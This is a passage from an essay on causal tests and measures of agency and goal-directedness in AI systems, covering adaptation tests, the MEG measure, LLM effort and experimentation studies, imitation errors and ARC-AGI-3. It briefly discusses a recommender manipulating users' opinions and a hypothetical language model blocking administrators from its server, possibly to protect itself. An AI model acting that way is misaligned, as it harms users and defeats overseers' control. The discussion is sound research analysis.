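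Even as a thought experiment, the procedure can correct a safety analysis. A system that recommends content may get more clicks by pushing people towards extreme views, because extreme views make their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy, which Everitt had helped to develop, rewards the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts from the user's original opinions, not for actual clicks. In the ordinary graph, the system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. But engineers would commonly build the model from records of past clicks. If people had reacted differently to recommended content, those records would be different, and so would the model's predictions and the trained policy. The policy therefore adapts to how content changes people's opinions, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that the system is influencing them in a goal-directed way. The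 ordinary graph can't reveal this problem because it is the same however engineers build the model.

### Frozen systems and the processes that made them

The thermostat fails this test by itself but passes it together with its designers. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most policies produced by reinforcement learning. The policy is frozen once training stops, but if the buttons had been the other way round during training, the game player would have learned to press the other one. So the training process counts as an agent, but the player it produces generally doesn't.

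Butlin counts the game player as an agent, but not a route planner whose map came from programmers. The adaptation test almost reverses these verdicts, since the planner passes and the game player fails. The test is the better guide to what each will do when conditions change.

The causal test is less discriminating when applied to whole training processes. AlexNet, the image classifier that Butlin compared to a heart, seems to pass once we include its training. If the training program had rewarded the label "panda" for pictures of gibbons, the network would have learned to give gibbons that label. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they think it reveals something important: simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. We therefore can't say whether something is an agent until we specify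 whether we mean the product alone or the product together with its makers.

### Language models that adapt within a conversation

Most language models have fixed parameters while people use them, but unlike the frozen game player, they can respond to new information they read. Suppose a model plans to free up space on a computer by running "tidy", a command for moving old files to an archive. The user mentions that since last week the command has permanently deleted the files instead. A competent model will look for another way to free up space. It chooses differently because the command would have a different effect, even though the model's parameters are the same.

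Whether the model's *policy* has changed depends on what we call the policy. If the policy maps observations to actions, and the user's remark is one of those observations, the model has applied the same policy to new input. But the remark has changed the policy if we define it as the rule the model follows for the rest of the conversation. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise a general form of this problem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The causal test requires someone to decide in advance which variables are mechanisms. One can draw a causal graph of essentially the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the test finds an agent in only one of the two graphs.

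Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people would usually adapt if they knew their actions had new consequences, and note that natural language makes it easy to inform them. A person who hears about the deleted files is also responding to input, but we would still say she had adapted. If we treat a language model the same way, it can pass the test within a conversation, without its training process, at least for the kinds of change it can learn about there.

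One example wouldn't establish this. The model might avoid the command only because the word "delete" usually appears alongside caution in its training text. A control based on the second and third steps of the procedure would be to tell the model that all the files are worthless duplicates, so deleting them would do no harm. If it still avoids the command, it was probably reacting to the word. A stricter experiment would change what the command does without telling the model and let it find out from the results.

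### From yes or no to how much

A mouse that runs to the cheese four times out of five seems less intent on getting it than one that runs to it every time. The adaptation test can't measure this difference, since it only determines whether an arrow exists.

In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a graded alternative based on compression. If a system pursues a goal, stating the goal describes its behaviour more briefly than listing what it does in every situation. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises their method as calculating the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device". Kenton and colleagues object that when a system has a single choice between left and right, its behaviour already has a very short description, which mentioning a goal can't shorten. They also object that the method considers only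 what the system actually does, so it may classify the rock that happens to fit the pipe as an agent.

Following Dennett, MacDermott and colleagues instead consider a system goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a goal helps to predict what it does. They call their measure of this *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

To calculate it, start with a utility function $\mathcal{U}$ that the system might be pursuing. A system can pursue a goal badly, so the hypothesis has to allow for different levels of competence. For each level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the system's actual policy $\pi$, and compare it with guessing at random:

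$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions, $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before decision $D$, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options at $D$.

In their version of the mouse example there is no ice, and the mouse can see where the cheese is. Suppose it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The policy that best predicts this also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50 with natural logarithms. Random guessing gives log ½, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always went to the cheese, the best prediction would have a log-probability of 0, and the mouse's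 MEG would be 0.69. A mouse that chose at random would have a MEG of 0.

MacDermott and colleagues wanted the measure to have three properties, and they prove that it does:

- *The units of utility do not matter.* Counting each piece of cheese as two points instead of one leaves the score the same. A common shortcut, which puts the utility function straight into a standard formula for noisy choice, lacks this property. For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, doubling the points would improve the log-probability of the prediction from −0.13 to −0.018.
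- *Random choice scores zero, and a uniquely optimal policy gets the highest possible score.* This maximum rises with the number of decisions and options, since a larger problem offers more opportunity to observe evidence of a goal.
- *A system has no goal-directedness towards anything it cannot affect.*

If the goal is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues show that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through nearer variables, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer variables. A system with plans for next week must therefore show some goal-directedness in how it affects tomorrow, even though next week's outcome cannot be observed yet.

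Their experiments used CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff that runs along the top row, while a wind sometimes pushes it an extra square upwards. When the researchers replaced a growing share of a good policy's moves with random ones, its MEG fell towards zero. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The best policy's MEG for the official goal fell, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence that the policy was trying to reach it. When they searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the score stayed high, because the policy headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal explained this well.

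These results confirm that the measure behaves sensibly in a small world, though MacDermott and colleagues warn that it may be impractical to compute in large ones. The score also depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any policy without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on its tendency to produce the text it produces would be uninformative.

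A more basic limitation is that MEG measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour under existing conditions. If we freeze the policy of the mouse that always runs to the cheese and then reverse its controls, it moves away from the cheese every time. Its MEG is still 0.69, because perfect avoidance gets the same score as perfect pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative for policies that do worse than chance. The mouse would then correctly score −0.69, but we would still have to reverse the controls to discover the failure. They suggest calculating MEG after interventions as future work. This would combine the two approaches, since a goal that the system really has should still predict its behaviour after someone changes the effects of its actions.

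Xu and Rivera looked for a measure that was easier to compute for large networks. They call a policy goal-directed if it looks like a near-optimal policy for some sparse reward, one that only a few situations provide, because earning such a reward takes foresight. In 10,000 small random environments, they trained a classifier to distinguish policies optimized for a reward from random ones. The most useful clue was whether the policy took actions that left it where it was, which reward-seeking policies tended to avoid.

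They also fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model, on mathematics problems. Some copies received a training signal from every token (a word or piece of a word), and others from only one or ten random tokens in each sequence. A classifier using the models' internal activity could mostly identify which copies had received the sparser signal, even on a different set of problems. The training signal therefore leaves a detectable trace, but it is much less clear that the trace has anything to do with goals, because learning from one random token doesn't require a model to plan ahead.

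### How hard do language models try?

A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability, or because it has the ability and does not fully use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by defining goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a goal that someone has given it. They measure it as

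$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

where $R_\pi$ is how well the model did, $R_{\pi_0}$ is how well random choices would do, and $R_{\pi_c^*}$ is how well a policy with the model's own abilities could do if it used them fully. If random choices would build a tower of 15 cm on average, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm, its score is 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

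The tasks involved three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In *Information Gathering*, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so it needed repeated measurements to estimate the heights well. In *Cognitive Effort*, it knew the heights and had to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In *Plan and Execute*, it also had to stack them, with a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia would appear. In the *Combined* task, the model also wasn't told the heights.

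Everitt and colleagues measured the models' capabilities by testing each part of the task separately. For Information Gathering, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which a builder made errors of the same size and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

They tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted every task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, although the difference was too small to be certain.

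The models' main fault was taking too few measurements. Each measured a block fewer times when the measurement was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Its towers were worse than they could have been.

Two further results suggest that this is a fairly stable trait. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when Everitt and colleagues knocked down a half-built tower to see which models would rebuild it. Encouragement made a limited difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse, but even with encouragement it performed well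 below its abilities.

Everitt and colleagues tested whether the Gemini models perform worse in long conversations by leading them through the parts of the task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves. Another explanation is harder to rule out. Developers often train models to be brief and to finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring may be balancing the user's goal against another one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measured only directedness towards the goal in the prompt.

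The models tested are now well over a year old, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering because they often invented the environment's replies. Its ranking is therefore a poor guide to current systems. Its method is more useful because it separates effort from ability, which ordinary test scores do not. But even a score of 1 would not show that a model had passed the adaptation test, since the researchers did not change what stacking or measuring did.

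### Agency relative to a frame

All of these methods require someone to choose the variables, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on this choice. If the mouse's graph leaves out the cheese, the mouse still responds to changes in the ice, and the procedure identifies the mouse's goal as being in a certain position.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They adapt four conditions for agency from Barandiaran's account of minimal agency, and argue that checking any of them requires first making an arbitrary choice. Together, these choices make up a *reference frame*.

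An agent must be an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings. When a person feels their way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the environment. Similarly, we might draw a learning program's boundary around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the best policy can depend on which we choose.

An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. Here Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' earlier point about dependence on causal variables.

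The third condition is having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could be described as having the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. A system that is indifferent to everything might do anything, so no behaviour can rule out indifference. To dismiss such descriptions, we need a further principle, such as a preference for goals that are simple or help with prediction.

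Finally, an agent must adapt. A policy that gives a fixed response to each situation is adaptive if adapting only requires its output to change when the situation does, but not if it requires a change in how the policy responds to the same situation. Whether the language model that was told about the deleted files counts as adaptive depends on which definition is used.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work and don't settle how to choose a frame. I think they are right that attributions of agency depend on a frame, but it doesn't follow that they are arbitrary. Speed depends on a frame too, and a passenger at rest relative to the train is still moving relative to the platform. Once we have chosen the variables and decided what counts as the policy, whether the mouse changes sides is a matter of fact, and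 our prediction can be wrong.

Some frames are also better than others. The graph without the cheese predicts that the mouse will always want the same position, and moving the cheese shows that this is false. Assigning the rock a goal adds nothing to what physics already predicts, and the rock would still roll however the consequences of rolling changed. Experiments also help with the indifferent system, because an indifferent mouse would have no reason to change sides whenever the cheese moved. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power might be a principle for choosing frames. If so, the choice is not arbitrary, at least for people who want to predict behaviour.

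Some choices remain, especially about where one agent ends and another begins, because a system can have several correct descriptions. In a common design for reinforcement learning, one component (the *actor*) chooses actions and another (the *critic*) estimates how good they are. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents, because the two components optimise different things. It finds one agent in a simpler graph that omits the critic, and Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. But they reject a graph that treats only the critic as an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence its environment or its reward.

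### In the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections target MEG. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, we can't tell from its choices whether it wanted to be swallowed.

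In such cases MEG is zero, which seems right. MacDermott and colleagues say it measures the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system's goals, and warn that a lack of evidence does not prove there is no goal. We could learn more about the mouse by putting some cheese in the grid.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. But sorting data points hardly counts as pursuing a goal, and Xu and Rivera's classifier used the models' activity, not their weights. The experiment is better evidence that raw weights are hard to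 interpret than that systems lack identifiable internal goals.

The point about interaction is stronger. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. Methods exist for analysing such situations, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes it hard to apply the formal measures to AI systems that interact with people and one another, although it does not show that those systems have no goals.

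Rajcic and Søgaard's most general objection is about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions clearly, but they would prefer to watch how behaviour develops in realistic simulations. Researchers would still have to decide which behaviour to look for.

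Experiments can settle many of these questions, though never all of them. One can offer the mouse a different cheese, or feed it first. One can also test an example that Rajcic and Søgaard take from AI safety, in which a language model blocks administrators' access to the server where it runs. The model may be trying to protect itself, or only to prevent an interruption to its task. To find out, one could arrange for another program to finish the task if the model is shut down, make sure the model knows this, and see whether it still blocks the administrators.

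## Treating one's own actions as interventions

A system that chooses actions for their consequences can still predict those consequences wrongly. One common mistake is to treat an action as evidence of its usual causes. People who visit a doctor are more often ill than people who don't, so someone who decided by correlation alone might avoid doctors to stay healthy. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) takes a similar example from Pearl and presents a theory of rational choice in which a decision-maker judges an action $a$ by the probability $P(c \mid do(a))$ of each consequence $c$, not by $P(c \mid a)$.

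The hospital system that stopped a useful treatment made this mistake about doctors' past decisions, and a system that learns by imitation can make the same mistake about its own.

### An expert, an imitator and two boxes

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and a coin toss decides which is which. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An imitator who lacks this knowledge watches thousands of rounds and learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. As long as the imitator only predicts the expert, it makes no mistakes. When the expert reaches for box 1, the imitator is right to be certain that the prize is there.

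When the imitator plays, the closest it can come to copying the expert is to open each box with probability one half. If it picks box 1, it predicts a win with certainty, because picking box 1 led to the prize in every round it has seen, but its real chance is one half. The example comes from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), which calls this mistake self-delusion.

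Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that the imitator picks. The two ways of predicting the result are

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1$$

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The first formula uses $P(\theta \mid a)$, which is right for the expert because the location of the prize caused the expert's choice. Nothing about the prize caused the imitator's choice, so the second formula leaves the probabilities of the two locations unchanged. As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose that a system should treat what it observes as evidence and what it does as an intervention. It can then learn from the effects of its actions, such as a frog jumping out, but not from the fact that it chose them. It also needs the right causal graph. If someone put the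 prize in whichever box the player chose, the imitator would be right to be certain.

The false certainty does no harm in a single round, because the imitator has already chosen, but it does harm when the choice is repeated. Ortega and colleagues simulated an imitator playing five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert it copied knew the best machine and chose it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator starts with machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as evidence, its probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%, because an expert's choice would be stronger evidence than one loss. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 8%.

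In one run of the simulation, an imitator of the first kind played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, about as many wins as a bad machine would be expected to produce. In two of the three runs with this kind of imitator, it settled mainly on a wrong machine. In all three runs where the agent treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine.

Language models face the same problem because each word they write becomes part of the text they read next. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps telling a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu, although the customer has said twice that the menu is tacos. People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually seen the menu, so a model trained on their writing may take its own sentence as evidence that they are. Training a later model on such text would reinforce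 the error.

Training can correct this. At each step the imitator picks an action, the expert then reveals what it would have done, and the training program adjusts the imitator towards the expert's answer. The game continues from the imitator's action, so the imitator learns that its own past choices carry no hidden information. But this method needs an expert who is available throughout training. If the imitator opens box 2 in a round where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem in general.

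The problem disappears if the imitator can see everything the expert relied on, such as a label on the box with the prize. It also shrinks as the system gathers outside evidence, so a chatbot with a clear question and plenty of context is less prone to delusion. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the problem altogether because it treats the system's actions as choices and doesn't try to explain them. The 2021 analysis proves that a pure imitator can delude itself but doesn't measure how often any chatbot does.

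### The brake light

The two-box imitator went wrong because it had too little information, but an imitator can also go wrong because it has too much. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Network A sees the road and the dashboard, and network B sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the human's actions well, but only B drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on. When A drives, the light stays off until A brakes, so A does not start braking.

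De Haan and colleagues tested this on five tasks: getting a weak car up a hill, making a simulated robot hop, and three Atari games. They compared two sets of networks. The networks and demonstrations were the same, except that one set could see the expert's previous action, which appeared as a number on the screen in the games. The networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better but played worse. An expert often repeats the previous move, so copying that move predicts the expert well even though it is a poor way to play.

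An earlier driving experiment, which de Haan and colleagues cite, fits this pattern. In a realistic video game, a network given the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one without it. But when it drove the car itself, it went about half as far and had about twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied widely. Testing an imitator on more recordings will not catch this fault, because the misleading correlation holds in those recordings too.

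Their fix has two stages. Each of the $n$ features the system observes may or may not cause the expert's action, so there are $2^n$ possible causal graphs. They first trained a single network while hiding random subsets of the features, so that it contained a policy for every graph. They then let policies for different graphs control the car or play the game, and moved towards the graphs whose policies earned the most reward. A policy that relies on the brake light can be identified because it soon crashes. On the hill and hopping tasks, a few tens of attempts were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost performance.

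De Haan and colleagues also tried asking the expert what it would do in situations where the policies disagreed. This worked on the two simpler tasks but not on the Atari games. Both versions require someone to break the input into separate features, which is difficult with camera images. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) adds that the original tests used simplified environments in which the researchers had planted the misleading variable themselves. It offers a method that learns from recordings alone, for the special case in which previous actions are the misleading variable. *GABRIL* (2025) still calls the problem common and tries to reduce it using data on where people look.

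### Learning to experiment by watching

In the brake-light case, a few tens of attempts at acting revealed what no number of recordings would have. This may seem to suggest that causal knowledge has to come from acting. Pearl had argued something close to this, that a system which only fits observed data stays on the bottom rung of the ladder of causation whatever objective it optimises.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a network can learn how to experiment just by watching. Each episode had five variables, A to E, connected by a new causal graph. An expert program first intervened on each variable in turn to see what changed. It then received a target, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The network learned only to predict the expert's actions.

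D had no influence on E, even indirectly, in any of the training graphs, but it was the main influence on E in the test graphs. The network now acted for itself, and it had to discover this new link through its own experiments and then use it. It earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the optimal strategy than to any of four simpler ones, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value so far or following the correlations. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, the network also learned to experiment on only those five, even for sets it had never seen.

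Lampinen and colleagues found this when the recordings contained experiments and the network could run its own during testing. Only watching during testing was not enough. On harder tasks, the learner also needed explanations. In one, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the learner had to find out which of these mattered. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could do this after reading four worked examples, even when the correct property had not mattered in any of them. It succeeded only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

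These results are consistent with the claim by Ortega and colleagues that one can't in general learn to act from an expert's recordings. Copying is safe when the copier can see what the expert's choice depends on. The expert in the five-variable task starts out ignorant and learns by experiment, so anyone watching can see its reasons for each action, but the expert with the two boxes knows something the copier can't see.

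Suppose the experts in the recordings do have secrets and never experiment. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, gives the example of a car that learns to move off when the car beside it does, instead of when the light turns green. Ghosh had simulated demonstrators replace some of their expert moves with random ones. The larger the share of random moves, the more accurately a passive learner recovered how the environment worked. The random moves do the job of a coin toss in a medical trial, since nobody's hidden knowledge explains them. (These were small coordination tasks with two to four agents, and the paper is a preprint.)

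So a learner can acquire causal knowledge without acting, provided that the data include someone's interventions. Text describes many interventions. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, the results of an experiment are still interventional data when someone reads about them in a paper. Pearl's argument remains correct for data in which nobody intervened, but language models don't learn from data of that kind.

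People may still learn more about causes by acting than by watching. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults four objects and a machine that some of the objects could switch on. Under an "or" rule, either of two objects was enough, and under an "and" rule the machine needed both. A third of the 306 participants chose and ran their own tests, a third watched a partner's tests, and a third proposed tests but saw the outcomes of a partner's instead. Under the "and" rule, 69% of the first group identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the second and 12% of the third, so designing good experiments evidently helps little if people can't see the results.

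### Language models as experimenters

Samiei and colleagues gave six language models the same task and let them choose their own tests. The table shows how often each model found both the objects and the rule.

| | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
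| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

"And" rules are harder because testing one object at a time reveals nothing. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), a 2025 experiment found that language-model agents reliably inferred "or" rules but failed on "and" rules, much as adults do. GPT-5 has largely overcome this weakness. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally stayed below the top human participants, but they defined the top participants as people who got everything right. GPT-5 did better than the average participant.

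Four objects and two rules allow only 32 hypotheses, and harder tasks reveal more about how the models experiment. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a budget for experiments on a simulated population and asked which variables directly affect an outcome. Suppose advertising affects a shop's sales only by bringing in more visitors. Changing the advertising changes sales, even though advertising is not a direct cause. To find the direct causes, an experimenter has to change one variable while holding the others fixed.

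The models rarely ran controlled experiments. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of controlled experiments, it found the right set of causes in 14 of 15 cases, compared with 9 of 15 when the results came from experiments that let the other variables vary. In another test, they showed it the causal graph and asked only for the size of each effect, and it still ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts. Multiplying the budget by 125 raised the rate at which agents identified the structure from 17% to 78%, but even then they ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes. They mostly used the larger budget to try more candidates.

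A different weakness is that agents can repair a system without correctly diagnosing what is wrong with it. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) showed this using simulated networks of 20 invented genes. In each network, either one gene or an outside signal was faulty. An agent could raise, lower or block any gene and see the effect on three traits, and then had to name the fault and propose a repair. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 networks of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. This is possible because a gene further down the chain can often compensate for a fault elsewhere.

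Since Gogleva and colleagues had built the networks, they could simulate every experiment an agent might have run. The available experiments could identify the fault in 53 of 60 networks. In sessions where an experiment could rule out another fault that initially looked possible, agents saw such a result 91% of the time, but reached the right diagnosis in only 30% of those cases. To find out why, the researchers gave seven models complete records of earlier investigations. When the record listed the result each of two possible faults would produce in each experiment, the models chose the correct fault 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out those results themselves, their accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The models could recognise decisive evidence but had trouble predicting what they would see if a hypothesis were true.

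These two studies appear to disagree, because Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to the design of experiments, while Gogleva and colleagues find that good evidence often goes unused. The difference arises partly because Liu and colleagues attribute each error to the earliest step at which the agent fell short, so an agent that never runs the right experiment cannot be counted as misreading it. Their agents also had to spend their budget on samples large enough to average out random differences between individuals. The gene networks in Gogleva and colleagues' study were deterministic apart from some measurement noise, and the budget was large enough to test every gene, so an agent would come across good evidence even with a poor plan.

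Other benchmarks provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *CausalGame* (2026) tests agents in games with misleading evidence, such as one where they see only the drones that survived, and concludes that none of them reliably thinks causally. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), a conventional algorithm recovered causal graphs better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But a random graph scored about as well as GPT-5.4, and Deb and colleagues present the results as a check on their benchmark.

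### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known current test of learning by acting is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet's earlier puzzles gave the solver worked examples and asked for an answer. In the new games, an agent has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal for itself (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the skills this requires: getting information by interacting, building a model that predicts what happens next, choosing which situations to aim for when rewards are sparse, and planning a route while correcting mistakes.

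When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model was Claude Opus 4.6, the model that repaired every medium-difficulty gene network. It scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness. (A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember.) Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that preserves its earlier reasoning from one step to the next.

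The gap between the two September scores shows how much performance depends on memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. An agent that forgets why it tried something is rather like Samiei's participants who proposed tests but saw other people's outcomes. Critics object that the second harness relies on features of OpenAI's own system, so the lower score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher score is also relevant to judging what Astra can do.

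Astra also explored efficiently, using 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than human players, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Some language models can therefore learn an environment by acting in it, despite the results from weaker models in the earlier experiments.

ARC-AGI-3 leaves out much of what made the other tasks hard. Its games are closed and deterministic, so an agent can trust a single result. The agent also makes every move itself, so it can't be misled by an expert acting on hidden information. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can explore, but weak evidence that it would avoid being misled by the brake light or run a controlled experiment in noisy data. Some developers have built that kind of discipline into their agents. Retrodict, which is listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, must check a proposed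 rule against everything it has recorded before it makes another move. Gogleva's agents failed most often at this checking step.

### Is a causal definition of agency circular?

All of this assumes that we can define causes before we define agents. Some philosophers instead define causes in terms of agents. *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (Menzies and Price, 1993) proposes that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. If agents are in turn defined as systems that choose actions for what they would cause, the two definitions are circular.

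Menzies and Price replied that people know what it is to bring something about from their own experience of acting, before they have any concept of a cause. They compared causation to colour. One can explain "red" as what looks red to normal observers, because a child can learn what looking red is from examples. Their theory also avoids the mistake of the two-box imitator, because they judge an action's effectiveness by assuming it is a free act that doesn't result from its usual causes and so gives no evidence about them.

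The difficulty is with causes that nobody could bring about, such as the movements of the earth's crust that cause an earthquake. Menzies and Price said that these cases resemble others in which people can intervene. James Woodward, who developed the leading alternative in *Making Things Happen* (2003), objected that a small model of an earthquake can look right and still work differently from the real thing. To know that the resemblance is the right kind, we would already need to know that the model and the earthquake have the same causes.

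Woodward defines an intervention without mentioning agents. Roughly, an intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$ sets $X$, overrides whatever normally determines it, affects $Y$ only through $X$, and is uncorrelated with the other causes of $Y$. A natural event can meet these conditions, as can a coin toss that decides which patients get a drug, so an intervention doesn't need an agent. An agent's action also isn't always an intervention. The expert's choice of a box doesn't meet the conditions, however freely the expert makes it, because it depends on where the prize is.

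One can object that Woodward's definition is also circular, since "sets" and "affects" are causal words. He accepts that it doesn't reduce causation to anything more basic. But we can test whether a drug causes recovery without already knowing the answer. We only have to know some *other* causal facts, such as that the coin had no influence on recovery except through the drug.

That is enough to keep a definition of agency from being circular, since the definition needs an account of causes that doesn't mention agents, but the account can use causal words. Woodward can also agree that children first learn about causes by pushing and pulling things, because how people learn the concept doesn't determine whether earthquakes had causes before people existed.

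## Why adapting to changed conditions requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent keeps its regret low under a large enough range of distribution shifts, it must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its design and training. Large neural networks have adapted to many tasks although nobody built a causal model into them. They could be relying on other regularities, such as the fact that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, but an agent robust enough to meet Richens and Everitt's condition can't rely on these alone.

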